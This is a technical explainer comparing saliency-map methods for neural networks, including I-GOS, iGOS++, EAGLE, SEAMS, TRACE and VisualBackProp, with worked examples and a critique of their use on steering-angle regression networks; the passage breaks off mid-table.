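Ordinary total variation charges the same price for a jump in the mask wherever it occurs. This is a poor fit for thin objects, because a mask that follows a leg closely has a long border. Bilateral total variation makes the price depend on the photograph:

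$$\mathrm{BTV}(M) = \sum_u e^{-\nabla I(u)^2/\sigma^2}\, \lVert \nabla M(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta$$

The exponential is a weight between 0 and 1. Where neighbouring pixels have the same colour, ∇I(u) is 0 and the weight is 1, so a jump in the mask incurs the full penalty. Where the colour changes sharply, the weight is close to 0 and a jump incurs almost no penalty. The mask can therefore end at the edge of a dark leg against a lighter background with little penalty, but each gap along the leg adds to the penalty.

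Khorram and colleagues set β to 2 and σ to 0.01. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.01 between neighbouring pixels reduces the weight to 0.37, and a difference of 0.03 reduces it to about 0.0001. On that scale, fur or feathers would also switch the penalty off inside an object, because the formula responds to any colour edge. It should therefore work best on smooth surfaces. In Khorram and colleagues' comparison on the tiger beetle, the map with the new penalty stays on the insect, while the map with ordinary total variation remains scattered.

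### What each part contributes

The ablations on ResNet50 show how much the results depend on how the two demands are combined. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Version | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 224 × 224 | Deletion, 28 × 28 | Insertion, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GOS | 0.0420 | 0.5846 | 0.1059 | 0.5986 |
| Insertion term in place of deletion | 0.0760 | 0.6192 | 0.1321 | 0.7231 |
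| Both terms, one mask | 0.0322 | 0.6175 | 0.2037 | 0.5103 |
| iGOS++ | 0.0328 | 0.7261 | 0.0929 | 0.7284 |
| iGOS++ without bilateral total variation | 0.0245 | 0.6742 | 0.0813 | 0.6825 |
| iGOS++ without noise | 0.0490 | 0.5943 | 0.0904 | 0.7108 |
| iGOS++ with a fixed step | 0.0332 | 0.5695 | 0.1052 | 0.7060 |

At 28 by 28, adding an insertion term to a single mask lowered the insertion score from 0.5986 to 0.5103 and almost doubled the deletion score. Optimising for insertion alone gave 0.7231, so the insertion term alone does not explain the drop. Khorram and colleagues attribute it to combining two competing losses, which can leave the search at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the objective is not at a minimum. At full resolution, the single mask with both terms beat I-GOS on both scores, so their claim that it performs worse than either term alone is true only of the coarse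 mask.

They also compared the single mask and iGOS++ on the combined loss, which is the deletion term minus the insertion term. This loss ranges from −1 to 1, and it is −1 when removing the region destroys the prediction and showing only the region fully restores it. At 28 by 28, with their usual penalties, the single mask averaged −0.374 over 500 images and iGOS++ averaged −0.649. The single mask optimises this loss directly, so its worse result suggests that the search failed to find a better mask.

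Each mask alone works well for its own task but poorly for the other. At full resolution, the deletion mask had a deletion score of 0.027 and an insertion score of 0.501, while the insertion mask had scores of 0.059 and 0.718. The product of the two masks scored 0.033 on deletion, close to the deletion mask, and 0.726 on insertion, slightly better than the insertion mask.

As with I-GOS, removing the smoothness penalty improves deletion and harms insertion. The choice of step size matters much more than it did in I-GOS. With a fixed step size instead of the line search, insertion at full resolution drops from 0.7261 to 0.5695, which is below the I-GOS score. The line search is also the main reason iGOS++ took 12 to 17 seconds per image, compared with 1.5 seconds for the rewritten I-GOS.

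The Oregon State group concluded that the insertion score matters much more than the deletion score, because adversarial masks do well on deletion. But Khorram and colleagues warn that relying on insertion alone can rank irrelevant background above the object, which is a reason to keep both terms. They used iGOS++ to find a fault in a classifier of chest X-rays.

### Explaining an answer in words

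To apply iGOS++ to vision-language models, Xing and colleagues first had to build a score. A classifier has a score for each class, but a vision-language model answers a question about a picture in a sentence of any length, which it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many of these tokens have little to do with the picture, so the average of all their probabilities would make a poor score.

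Their example is a painting that LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, attributed to Leonardo da Vinci. When the picture was completely blurred, the model named Vincent van Gogh instead. But words such as "painting" and "by" in the original answer stayed about as likely as before, because they can be predicted from grammar and context. The later pieces of Leonardo's name also stayed about as likely, because they follow from the first piece.

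Xing and colleagues therefore compare the probability of each token a_t with the real image I and with the blurred one Ĩ, given the question Q and the preceding tokens:

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, I, Q) - \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, \tilde{I}, Q)$$

If blurring lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.09, the log ratio is about 2.3. A drop from 0.95 to 0.90 gives about 0.05. The method keeps the tokens whose log ratio is above a threshold, except the first token of the answer, which often just sets the structure of the sentence. It then uses the sum of the remaining tokens' log probabilities in place of the class score. On MMVP, a benchmark of 300 visual questions, selecting tokens this way raised the insertion score from 0.784 to 0.811 compared with using the whole sentence. It made almost no difference on the CV-Bench benchmark.

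They also returned to a single mask for both demands. Separate masks scored slightly better on five of six measures but took 19.1 seconds per sample instead of 7.4. It is surprising that a single mask works here, since it failed on ResNet50, and the reason is still unclear. The extra penalty that fades during the search does not explain it, because removing that penalty hardly changed the scores on two of the three benchmarks.

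Xing and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision, Cambrian and Mini-Gemini. Some of the models' answers depended very little on the image. For 25% of the MMVP questions, blurring the image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30%, compared with 3% of questions for Cambrian. The researchers dropped questions that any of the main models could answer with so little use of the image, which left between 34% and 47% of each benchmark. Their findings about which parts of an image the models use apply only to the remaining questions.

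On those questions, LLaVA-OneVision, which processes an image at several resolutions, tended to rely on small details. Cambrian, which combines four vision encoders (the networks that turn an image into features), relied on wider areas. Changing the vision encoder had a statistically significant effect on the maps (p = 0.0008). Changing the size of the language model did not (p = 0.121), though this is only weak evidence that size has no effect.

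The researchers also judged 100 samples by eye. Models sometimes gave the right answer when the map marked a region that looked irrelevant, and they often got spatial and reasoning questions wrong when it marked the right one. In a separate comparison, the maps' rank correlation with human attention maps was about −0.2. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the models, which don't need to use the regions people look at. Errors in the maps could also explain it, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

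Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, object to how this method selects tokens. A token's probability can rise and then fall as more of the image appears, so similar probabilities with and without the image don't prove that the token is independent of it. Their method, EAGLE, adds up the sufficiency and necessity scores of whichever tokens the user chooses. It divides the image into regions and repeatedly selects the region that increases the total most.

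EAGLE had better deletion and insertion scores than iGOS++ on every model in their tests, but its search optimises nearly the same quantities that those scores measure. It was also slower, taking 436 seconds per image for captions by the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 63 for iGOS++. EAGLE used less graphics memory, 18 gigabytes compared with 97, because it needs no gradients.

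### Keeping the prediction unchanged

Other recent methods drop the demand for necessity. SEAMS, the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, looks for a small region that keeps a network's output as it was. The output g can be a class probability or a whole internal representation of the image. SEAMS minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\,\lVert g(A(\tilde{x})) - g(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda_\alpha\,\alpha$$

where x is the original image, x̃ is a version with only part of it intact, and α is a budget for the average mask value. A stands for random crops, rotations and colour changes, which make it harder for a mask to succeed through exact pixel values.

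The squared difference gives SEAMS a different aim from insertion in iGOS++. Suppose a network gives "ice cream" a probability of 0.47. The iGOS++ objective would reward a region that raises this to 0.99. SEAMS would penalize the same region by 0.52², or about 0.27, because the output has changed. In this respect, SEAMS stays closer to the network's actual prediction, including its uncertainty.

That probability comes from a photograph of a sundae, for which a vision transformer also gave "chocolate sauce" a probability of 0.44. SEAMS marked the white scoop for "ice cream" and the brown drizzle for "chocolate sauce", and each mask covered less than 2% of the image.

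SEAMS also fills the hidden part of the image differently. It mixes a blurred copy of the photograph with a distractor, which is a strongly warped and recoloured copy. The distractor is meant to stop the mask from relying on leftover colours and textures. Even so, the blur seems to supply part of what the network needs. With blur around the selected region, the probability was 0.93 for a spaniel and 1.00 for a coucal, a kind of bird, compared with 0.34 and 0.26 with plain grey. The sharp borders of the grey fill may explain some of the difference. A region is therefore sufficient only in combination with a particular filling, which is also true of the insertion term in iGOS++.

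The difference in aims is clearest when a picture contains several copies of an object. One strawberry from a basket may be enough to preserve the prediction "strawberry", so SEAMS tends to mark only one or a few. A mask would have to cover all of them to destroy the prediction.

A comparison of SEAMS and iGOS++ on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 fits this account. When the researchers kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from their surroundings, the average probability of the class was 74% with SEAMS and 43% with iGOS++. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels first, iGOS++ did better, with an area under the curve of 27 against 40 for SEAMS, where lower is better. Each method did better on the test closest to its own objective, although iGOS++ was also meant to preserve the prediction.

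Gu and colleagues fix the size of the region in advance. Their method, TRACE, divides the image into 64 regions and samples masks that show exactly k of them. It keeps the masks with the highest scores, makes their regions more likely in the next round, and returns the best mask it tried. The formula can include necessity, but the main experiments use only sufficiency, which halves the number of times the network has to run for each mask.

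Researchers tested TRACE and iGOS++ on a model's false answers about objects in pictures, looking for a part of each image that would make the model answer correctly. For a small Qwen2.5-VL model, a single TRACE mask corrected 255 of 270 answers. iGOS++ corrected 196, even though the researchers checked its whole insertion curve. In many cases, then, iGOS++ missed a region that would have corrected the answer.

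The methods differ both in what they require of a region and in how they limit its size:

| Method | The region must be | What limits its size |
|---|---|---|
| I-GOS | Necessary | A penalty with a fixed weight |
| iGOS++ | Necessary and sufficient | A penalty with a fixed weight |
| EAGLE | Necessary and sufficient | The number of regions the user asks for |
| SEAMS | Sufficient | A budget adjusted during the search |
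| TRACE | Sufficient | An exact number of regions |

All of these methods explain an already trained network. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) instead trains a classifier together with a second network that produces the masks. The classifier learns from both complete images and images with noise in the masked areas, so masked images are no longer unlike its training data. This removes one source of adversarial masks.

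Formby and colleagues also criticise area penalties like the one in iGOS++, because a mask can satisfy them by dimming the whole image slightly. They push mask values towards 0 or 1 instead. Their masks show which pixels the classifier received, which is stronger evidence than a search after training can give. But the network that produces the mask receives the whole image, so the mask's shape could carry information about the hidden part. The approach also can't be used to explain an existing classifier, as I-GOS and iGOS++ can.

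## How does VisualBackProp carry feature maps back to the image?

VisualBackProp builds its map by averaging, enlarging and multiplying the feature maps that a network already computes to make a prediction. It doesn't change the image or rerun the network, whereas I-GOS and its successors do both, often hundreds of times. Bojarski and colleagues kept VisualBackProp simple because they wanted to debug steering networks in real time, and they required a map to take less computation than the prediction itself.

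VisualBackProp is meant to combine the relevance of the deep feature maps with the sharpness of the shallow ones. For example, NetSVF, one of the two steering networks in the VisualBackProp paper, passes a picture 640 pixels wide through ten convolutional layers, and each of its deepest feature maps is a single row of 17 cells. Each cell depends on a patch of 125 by 125 pixels, so its position shows roughly how far left or right something is, but not how high up. The first layer's maps have 123 rows and 638 columns. They can place an edge to within a pixel or two, but they may respond to the edge of a shadow as strongly as to a lane marking.

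Multiplying deep and shallow maps keeps a sharp edge only where the deep maps are also active. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues, 2017) describes the deeper activations as masks for the shallower ones and applies the method to PilotNet, the network that steered NVIDIA's test car.

Despite the method's name, Bojarski and colleagues chose to carry back activations rather than gradients, because a large gradient doesn't guarantee a large contribution. If an input of 0.01 has a weight of 50, the gradient is 50 but the input adds only 0.5 to the sum. An input of 10 with a weight of 1 adds 10, though its gradient is only 1.

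### The steps

1. Run the network once on the image and keep the feature maps after each ReLU.
2. Average the feature maps within each layer, cell by cell. This leaves one map per layer.
3. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the maps in the layer before it.
4. Multiply the enlarged map, cell by cell, by the averaged map of that earlier layer.
5. Enlarge the product and multiply it by the next earlier map, and so on back to the first convolutional layer.
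6. Enlarge the last product to the size of the image and rescale its values to between 0 and 1.

The enlargement is a deconvolution, which spreads one cell over a patch of cells, reversing the way a convolution combines a patch into one cell. VisualBackProp sets all the deconvolution's weights to 1 and its biases to 0, so it copies each value onto every cell of the patch and adds the copies where patches overlap. The deconvolution uses the same filter size and stride (the distance between neighbouring filter positions) as the convolution that produced the map, so each value returns to exactly the cells that fed into it.

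Overlapping patches can leave a fine grid pattern in the mask. PilotNet's first layer has 5 by 5 filters and a stride of 2, so away from the borders some pixels lie under nine filter positions and others under six or four. Even if the last product were uniform, some pixels in the mask would be more than twice as bright as others nearby. This pattern comes from how the network connects its pixels and is unrelated to the road.

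These steps assume a simple chain of layers, but residual networks such as ResNet50 also have shortcuts that carry values past some layers. *VisualBackProp for learning using privileged information with CNNs* (2018) adapts the method by treating each block of layers as one step. It uses the feature maps at the end of each block and a single deconvolution to get from one block to the one before.

### An example with eight pixels

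In this example, a network with two convolutional layers processes a one-dimensional image of eight pixels. Both layers have a filter size and stride of 2, so their patches do not overlap. The averaged feature maps are (0.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1) for the first layer and (0.5, 0) for the second.

Enlarging the deep map gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Multiplying it by the earlier map gives (0.1, 0.4, 0, 0). Enlarging this product gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0), and dividing by the largest value gives the finished mask:

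$$(0.25,\ 0.25,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$$

The third value in the earlier map, 0.6, is the second largest in that layer, but it disappears because the deep layer did not respond in that half of the picture. In the other half, the deep map has the same value at every pixel, so the difference between 0.25 and 1 comes entirely from the first layer. Pixels 3 and 4 get the same score because the first layer combines them into one cell. Bojarski and colleagues therefore describe the method as finding sets of pixels that contribute together, rather than scoring each pixel individually.

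The last step removes information about the overall strength of the response. If the deep map were (0.05, 0) instead of (0.5, 0), the final mask would be the same. Peng's code for a small driving network, published in *Heat Map for Self-driving Model*, prints the largest value in each mask before rescaling. This value was about 2,670 for one frame and 7,730 for another, and rescaling turned both into 1. Two equally bright overlays can therefore come from very different levels of activity.

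Averaging also loses information, because a strong response from one filter can produce a lower average than weak responses from all of them. NetSVF has 128 filters in its last convolutional layer. If one filter outputs 10 at some position and the rest output 0, the average there is about 0.08. If all 128 output 0.1, the average is 0.1.

Ready-made code can differ from the published steps, so it is worth checking. *visual_back_prop.py*, a script on GitHub for a network like PilotNet, first standardises the deepest averaged map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread, which makes below-average values negative. In the eight-pixel example, the mask becomes roughly (0.57, 0.57, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.36, 0.36). The last two pixels now score above zero, although the deep layer did not respond to them.

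### Contribution as a flow

Bojarski and colleagues also wanted a theoretical justification for the method, which they say most visualisation methods lack. They describe the network as a flow from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. Each pixel sends out its value, and each connection multiplies the flow by its learned weight. Each neuron adds up the flow it receives, loses some of it, and passes on the rest.

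The loss comes from the bias and the ReLU. If the bias is −b, a neuron with a total input of z has the activation ReLU(z − b), which equals z − min(z, b), so the neuron loses min(z, b). With b = 2, an input of 5 loses 2 and passes on 3, while an input of 1 is lost entirely.

In a network without losses, a pixel's contribution would be its value multiplied by a sum over all paths from the pixel to the last convolutional layer. Each path adds the product of its weights to the sum. For example, a pixel with a value of 0.5 and a single path with weights 2 and 3 would contribute 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3.

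To account for the losses, Bojarski and colleagues divide each neuron's activation among its inputs in proportion to their size. Suppose a neuron receives 4 from one source and 1 from another, and loses b = 2. Its activation is 3, so the method attributes 2.4 to the first source and 0.6 to the second. This is the same as multiplying each input by 3/5, the activation divided by the total input.

For an active neuron, the total input is the activation plus b. The contribution of pixel X, with value v(X), is therefore the first formula below. The second is what their theorem gives for VisualBackProp:

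$$\begin{aligned}\text{Flow model:}\quad & \phi(X) = v(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}\frac{a_e}{a_e+b_e}\,w_e \\ \text{VisualBackProp:}\quad & \phi_{\mathrm{VBP}}(X) = c\,v(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}a_e\end{aligned}$$

Here P runs over the paths from the pixel, and e runs over the connections on a path. w_e is the learned weight of connection e, and a_e and b_e are the activation and bias of the neuron at its far end. The constant c is the same for every pixel, so it does not affect the finished map.

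The proof mostly consists of multiplying out the averages. Suppose two successive layers have two filters each, with activations p₁ and p₂ in the first layer and q₁ and q₂ in the second. Multiplying their averages gives

$$\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\cdot\frac{q_1+q_2}{2} = \frac{1}{4}\,(p_1q_1 + p_1q_2 + p_2q_1 + p_2q_2)$$

which has one term for each of the four paths. Adding the copies where patches overlap takes care of paths through different positions. Any path through a silent neuron contributes zero, as it should.

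### What the algorithm leaves out

Both formulas add up products over the same paths, but the flow model's products include an extra factor of w_e / (a_e + b_e) at every connection. VisualBackProp therefore leaves out the learned weights, including their signs, and the correction for the bias. The weights still affect the map indirectly, because they determine the activations.

A two-pixel image and two layers without biases can show the effect. Both pixels have the value 1, and the first layer copies them with a filter of width 1 and a weight of 1, giving the map (1, 1). The second layer combines the two cells with weights of 3 and −1, so its activation is 3 − 1 = 2. In the flow model, the first pixel contributes 3 and the second −1, which add up to the activation. VisualBackProp enlarges the activation to (2, 2) and multiplies it by (1, 1), so both pixels score 2. But removing the first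 pixel would stop the second-layer neuron from firing, while removing the second would raise its activation to 3.

If the second weight is 0 instead of −1, the second pixel has no influence. The activation becomes 3, and VisualBackProp gives both pixels a score of 3. Similarly, in the proof with four paths, the term p₁q₂ counts even if the network has learned a weight of zero between those two filters.

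Suppose one shallow filter responds to shadows but has no effect on the deeper layers, while another responds to lane markings and activates those layers. Where a shadow lies close to a lane marking, the deep maps are active because of the marking and the shallow average is high on both, so the final map would highlight the shadow as well. Multiplication can remove irrelevant detail where the deep layers are inactive, but it can't separate relevant from irrelevant detail inside a patch where they are active.

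VisualBackProp also omits the bias correction, which has a similar effect. One neuron may receive an input of 1 and lose nothing to its bias, while another receives 10 and loses 9. Both have an activation of 1, so VisualBackProp treats them alike, although in the flow model the first passes on all of its input and the second only a tenth.

Multiplying activations layer after layer also exaggerates differences between regions. In a network without biases, making an isolated region twice as bright doubles every activation it causes and doubles its contribution. But its score before rescaling doubles once per layer, so it becomes 32 times as high after five layers and 1,024 times as high after ten. The brighter region still correctly ranks first, but a region that contributes half as much as another may be practically invisible in the overlay, so colour strength is a poor guide to relative influence.

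### Do small kernels close the gap?

Bojarski and colleagues argue that the missing factor makes little difference between the formulas in practice when the kernels, the grids of weights that make up the filters, are small. A small kernel connects each neuron to few others, so there are few paths.

This doesn't follow, because each connection has its own missing factor, however few connections there are. In the two-pixel example, each pixel has exactly one path, yet the contributions are 3 and −1 while the scores are equal.

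There are also many paths. The number of connections depends on the number of filters as well as the size of the kernel. NetSVF's kernels are all 3 by 3, about as small as kernels usually get, but its layers have 32 to 128 filters. A neuron in the last convolutional layer takes input from 9 positions in each of 128 feature maps, or 1,152 neurons. Multiplying such numbers through all ten layers and dividing by the number of pixels gives about 10²⁴ paths per pixel. Even if nine out of ten neurons in every layer were inactive, about 10¹⁴ paths per pixel would remain.

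Bojarski and colleagues also make a weaker suggestion, that the flow contribution might be a nearly monotonic function of VisualBackProp's score. The two would then rank pixels in almost the same order even if their values differed, which would be enough for most uses of a saliency map. They leave this as a conjecture, and their evidence is that the maps look sensible. It fails in the two-pixel example, where the pixels have equal scores but contributions of opposite sign. It could still hold approximately in trained networks, and computing both formulas for a small network would test this directly. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) calls the method a "computationally efficient heuristic", which is a fair description despite the theorem.

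### Does the pixel's own value count?

The theorem's formula also contains the factor v(X), the pixel's value. With this factor, a black pixel (value 0) would always score 0, and a pixel of brightness 200 would score ten times as much as a neighbour of brightness 20 with the same paths.

The algorithm does not seem to multiply by the image. The published steps multiply only averaged feature maps, although they continue "until the input is reached", which could mean that the last multiplication uses the image. The proof derives the product of activations along the paths but does not show where v(X) would enter. Peng's code and *visual_back_prop.py* both enlarge the map one last time and rescale it, without multiplying it by the image.

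Leaving the pixel value out is probably an improvement, because it avoids the problem that integrated gradients have with black pixels, so a dark tyre can score as highly as a white line. But it also means the theorem describes a slightly different algorithm from the one people run. In practice, the mask is proportional to the sum over paths alone, and only before the final rescaling.

### The output layers play no part

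Both formulas end at the last convolutional layer. The flow model measures how much a pixel contributes to the activations in that layer, but does not account for what the rest of the network does with them. Even an exact calculation of φ would therefore not explain the steering angle.

In the eight-pixel example, the deep map is (0.5, 0). If the network's steering angle is 20 times the first of these values, and positive angles mean right, it steers 10 degrees to the right. Changing the output weight from 20 to −20 makes it steer 10 degrees to the left, but the feature maps don't change, so the mask is still (0.25, 0.25, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). If the weight is 0, the network drives straight ahead whatever is in the picture, and the mask still highlights pixels 3 and 4.

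In larger networks too, the weights of the fully connected layers cannot affect the map once training is over. NetSVF has three such layers after its convolutional ones, and going by the layer sizes in the paper, they hold more than four fifths of the network's weights. The last layer computes the steering angle as a weighted sum of 512 values plus a bias. Reversing the signs of those weights and the bias would swap left and right in every prediction without changing any map.

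Peng's code copies the five convolutional layers into a second network, leaves out everything after them, and computes the maps from the copy. The original network has two outputs, one for the steering angle and one for the throttle. The copy has neither, so a developer would get the same map for an image whether they wanted to know why the car turned or why it slowed down.

This would matter less if the convolutional layers had already discarded everything irrelevant to steering. Training pushes them toward doing so, because the error in the predicted angle is the only signal that adjusts their weights. The output therefore influences the map indirectly, through training. But Bojarski and colleagues point out that end-to-end training sets no hard boundary in PilotNet between the layers that extract features and those that act as the controller. The fully connected layers may make no use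 of some features the convolutional layers detect, or depend on some much more than others. Only a test on the output, such as the one Bojarski's team ran by shifting parts of road images, can show whether this happens in a particular network.

An I-GOS map can be wrong because the search failed, but the search is at least optimizing the right quantity, since its objective includes the network's output. VisualBackProp computes its own quantity without a search and gives the same result every time. However, that quantity can differ from the influence on the output, and the map doesn't show when it does.

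### Speed, and maps that look alike

The main argument for VisualBackProp is its speed. Bojarski and colleagues compared it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which they considered the state of the art. LRP divides the network's output among the neurons of the layer before, then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer, until the whole output has reached the pixels. On a laptop graphics card, a GeForce GTX 970M, a VisualBackProp map took 2.0 milliseconds on average and an LRP map took 24.6. Bojarski and colleagues report that the two programs were similarly optimised.

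VisualBackProp is fast because it works with one averaged map per layer, whereas LRP has to go back through the individual connections. For each position in NetSVF's last convolutional layer, the network performs about 147,000 multiply-add operations, since each of the 128 filters has 1,152 weights. VisualBackProp needs 128 additions for the average and a few operations to enlarge and multiply it, which is roughly a thousandth of the work.

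At 30 frames per second, a program has 33 milliseconds for each frame. On that laptop card, LRP would use most of this time, while VisualBackProp would use very little. I-GOS takes more than a second per image, so it is too slow for live use. The NVIDIA team ran VisualBackProp in its test car, where a monitor showed the highlighted regions during the drive. The method is also fast enough for processing large collections of images and for tracking a network during training.

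The comparison with LRP matters less to someone choosing a method today, because LRP is not the only alternative. A plain gradient map needs one backward pass, and *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* notes that gradient-based methods do not require a prohibitive amount of computation, though it found no notable use of them in end-to-end driving. VisualBackProp has the practical advantage of needing only the feature maps. The survey gives examples of VisualBackProp applied to segmented images, where colours represent object types, and to flat projections of laser scans.

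The code that Bojarski and colleagues released in 2016 also saves the averaged feature maps and the intermediate masks. A developer can use these to find the layer at which a region dropped out, which is harder to do with a mask from an optimiser. The method stops at the last convolutional layer, but this is no drawback here because the developer is examining only the convolutional layers.

The other argument is that VisualBackProp's maps look very similar to those from LRP. Bojarski and colleagues show the two side by side for road scenes and for a network that sorts traffic signs into 43 categories. They compare the maps by eye and don't measure the similarity. If the maps are in fact similar, that is a good reason to choose VisualBackProp over LRP, since it produces much the same map in a twelfth of the time, but it is a weaker reason to trust either map.

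Although LRP starts from the output, VisualBackProp's agreement with it does not necessarily show that VisualBackProp captures the output's influence. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) examined eight methods that send relevance backwards by modified rules, including LRP, and found that only DeepLIFT's maps depended on the weights of the later layers. VisualBackProp was not among the eight, but its algorithm never uses the fully connected layers, so its maps cannot depend on their weights. If LRP's maps also ignore the later layers, the two methods could agree closely and both fail to explain the prediction. However, LRP is a family of rules, and the result may not apply to the version that Bojarski and colleagues used, which has a stabilising constant of 100.

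*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more favourably. It argues that they represent the input information a network uses in its decision and should not be treated as scores for each input. VisualBackProp's maps can be read in a similar way, but they only show where activity persisted through all the convolutional layers, and later layers may not have used it.

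## Can these methods explain a predicted number as well as a class?

VisualBackProp runs on a regression network without changes, but the I-GOS objective has to be rewritten before it can explain a predicted number. The hard part is deciding what it would mean to remove the evidence for a steering angle of, say, 4 degrees.

### Steering angles from recorded drives

Bojarski and colleagues trained two networks, NetSVF and NetHVF, on recordings that the online school Udacity released for self-driving research. They kept only images from the centre camera, dropped those taken at low speed, and converted the remaining 210,000 to greyscale. Each image came with the steering wheel angle at that moment. They used 190,000 images for training and 20,000 for testing. The networks received no labels for lane markings or cars.

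They computed the map for one image at six points in training, between 0.1 and 32 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). The highlighted area gradually settled on the lane markings. Most of the maps they show for test images also highlight lane markings. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left marking disappeared and the highlight moved to the right one. Where shadows fell across the road, the maps highlighted the lanes only between the shadows. In another scene, the maps highlighted other cars and no lanes.

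The maps also left out lines painted across the road, which have strong edges too. This is better evidence than the highlighted lanes, because a method that merely traced edges would have marked both.

In one sharp turn, NetHVF missed the correct angle by 20.7 degrees, and the map showed it relying on a poor visual cue. Bojarski and colleagues take this to suggest that large errors and poor cues go together, but a single frame can't establish a correlation. They could have tested it on all 20,000 test images, for example by comparing the error with the share of the highlight that fell on lane markings. Instead they judged the maps by eye, saying that no standard measure existed.

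### Moving the highlighted region

The PilotNet paper also tests whether the highlighted regions control the steering. PilotNet's output is 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius. A straight path has an infinite radius, so its output is 0.

Bojarski and colleagues selected every pixel whose score in the VisualBackProp map exceeded a threshold. They widened the selected region by 30 pixels, a number chosen by trial and error, to allow for the large patches that deep layers respond to. They then made three kinds of altered image by shifting only the selected region, only the rest of the image, or the whole image sideways.

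Shifting the selected region changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, and the change grew in proportion to the shift. Shifting only the rest of the image had a much smaller effect.

Shifting part of the image is a good test for a steering network because it needs no blur or grey fill. PilotNet had also learned to respond to this kind of change, since its training data included simulated views from a car that was off-centre or at an angle. The shift leaves a seam that could itself affect the output, but the seam is unlikely to explain the result, because shifting the background leaves one along the same border and changed the steering much less.

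The test therefore supports the claim that the widened region contains most of what PilotNet uses to find its position on the road. It is weaker evidence of how well VisualBackProp chose that region, because there was no control region of equal size. The widening may have made the region very large. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) retrained PilotNet for Australian roads on 200-by-66-pixel images to match NVIDIA's data. If Bojarski's team widened the region at that size, a single selected pixel could grow to 61 by 61 pixels, or 28% of the image.

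Testing a rival method would have been just as useful, because an edge detector followed by the same widening would also have covered the lane markings and road edges, and might have passed. The test also treats the region as a whole, so it can't show whether the brightest pixels in the map matter more than the faint ones, or whether some parts of the region have no effect. The paper gives the results only as a plot of steering against shift.

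### A map without a direction

VisualBackProp works on any output because it ignores the output layers. For the same reason, the map can't show whether a region pushed the number up or down.

This matters less for classes, because people usually ask what supported the prediction. For a steering angle, both directions matter equally. Suppose a car is in the middle of its lane. The left marking pushes the network to steer right, the right marking pushes it to steer left, and the two effects cancel to give an angle of 0. VisualBackProp might highlight both markings equally. If the car then drifted left, a developer would want to know which region had caused this, and the map wouldn't show it.

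The developer could find out by blurring one highlighted region and running the network again. If the output moves to the right, the region had been shifting it to the left. This takes one extra run per region, which adds little computation for a few regions but makes the method somewhat slower.

Integrated gradients directly give each pixel a positive or negative value. Mehraban and colleagues applied them to PilotNet but reported only the share of total attribution in each part of the road. A network trained on American roads had 25% of its attribution to the left of the lane, 42% inside it and 33% to the right. Training on mirrored American images instead raised the share on the left to 75%.

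This network steered worst of all on Australian roads, with a mean squared error of 930, even though its attribution looks like an excellent adaptation to driving on the left. The best network, trained first on the mirrored images and then on Australian ones, had an error of 3.5 and 53% of its attribution on the left. A large share of attribution in the expected place is therefore poor evidence that a network steers well. The shares also omit the attribution's sign, so they can't show whether the left side of the road shifted the predicted steering in the correct direction.

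### What a mask search loses without classes

Qi and colleagues tested I-GOS only on classifiers, and Khorram and colleagues did the same with iGOS++. A brief search of the preprint server arXiv found no use of either method on a regression network. The discussion of I-GOS and regression below is therefore mostly reasoning from the method's objective function.

Qi and colleagues designed I-GOS for a score that has a minimum, which the baseline image nearly reaches. A network that predicts age has no such minimum, and for a heavily blurred face it still predicts an age, perhaps one near the average in its training data, rather than zero or a lowest value.

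Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, faced the same problem when they adapted the deletion and insertion scores to regression. They found that generally neither the original output nor the baseline's output was near zero. The output could also rise and fall several times as they switched inputs to their baseline values one by one. Sometimes the two outputs were almost equal because large effects from individual inputs cancelled out.

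Regression also gives no natural direction in which to change the output. A lower probability means less evidence for a class, but a smaller steering angle has no such meaning. If positive angles mean right, minimising the output means looking for the region whose removal makes the car turn left as sharply as possible. The search could keep lowering the angle past any value that the network gives for a real road, whereas a probability can't fall below 0. This seems to leave more room for adversarial masks.

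I-GOS also has a more practical problem with units, because the weights of its area and smoothness penalties suit a score between 0 and 1. Expressing an angle in radians instead of degrees divides the output by about 57 but leaves the penalties unchanged, so the same settings would produce a much smaller region. Anyone applying I-GOS to regression would have to rescale the output or choose new weights.

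### Three objectives and their answers

There are at least three ways to replace the class score in the objective:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Lower the output:}\quad & f\big(\Phi(I,M)\big) \\ \text{Match the baseline:}\quad & \big(f(\Phi(I,M)) - f(\tilde I)\big)^2 \\ \text{Move away from the original:}\quad & -\big(f(\Phi(I,M)) - f(I)\big)^2\end{aligned}$$

Here f is the predicted number, I is the image and Ĩ is the baseline image. The search would minimise one of these expressions plus the usual penalties.

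Suppose a network's output is 10a − 6b, where a and b are the visible fractions of two regions of equal size. The output is 4 for the full image, where a = b = 1, and 0 for the baseline image, where a = b = 0.

| Removed | Output | Distance from the baseline's 0 | Distance from the original 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
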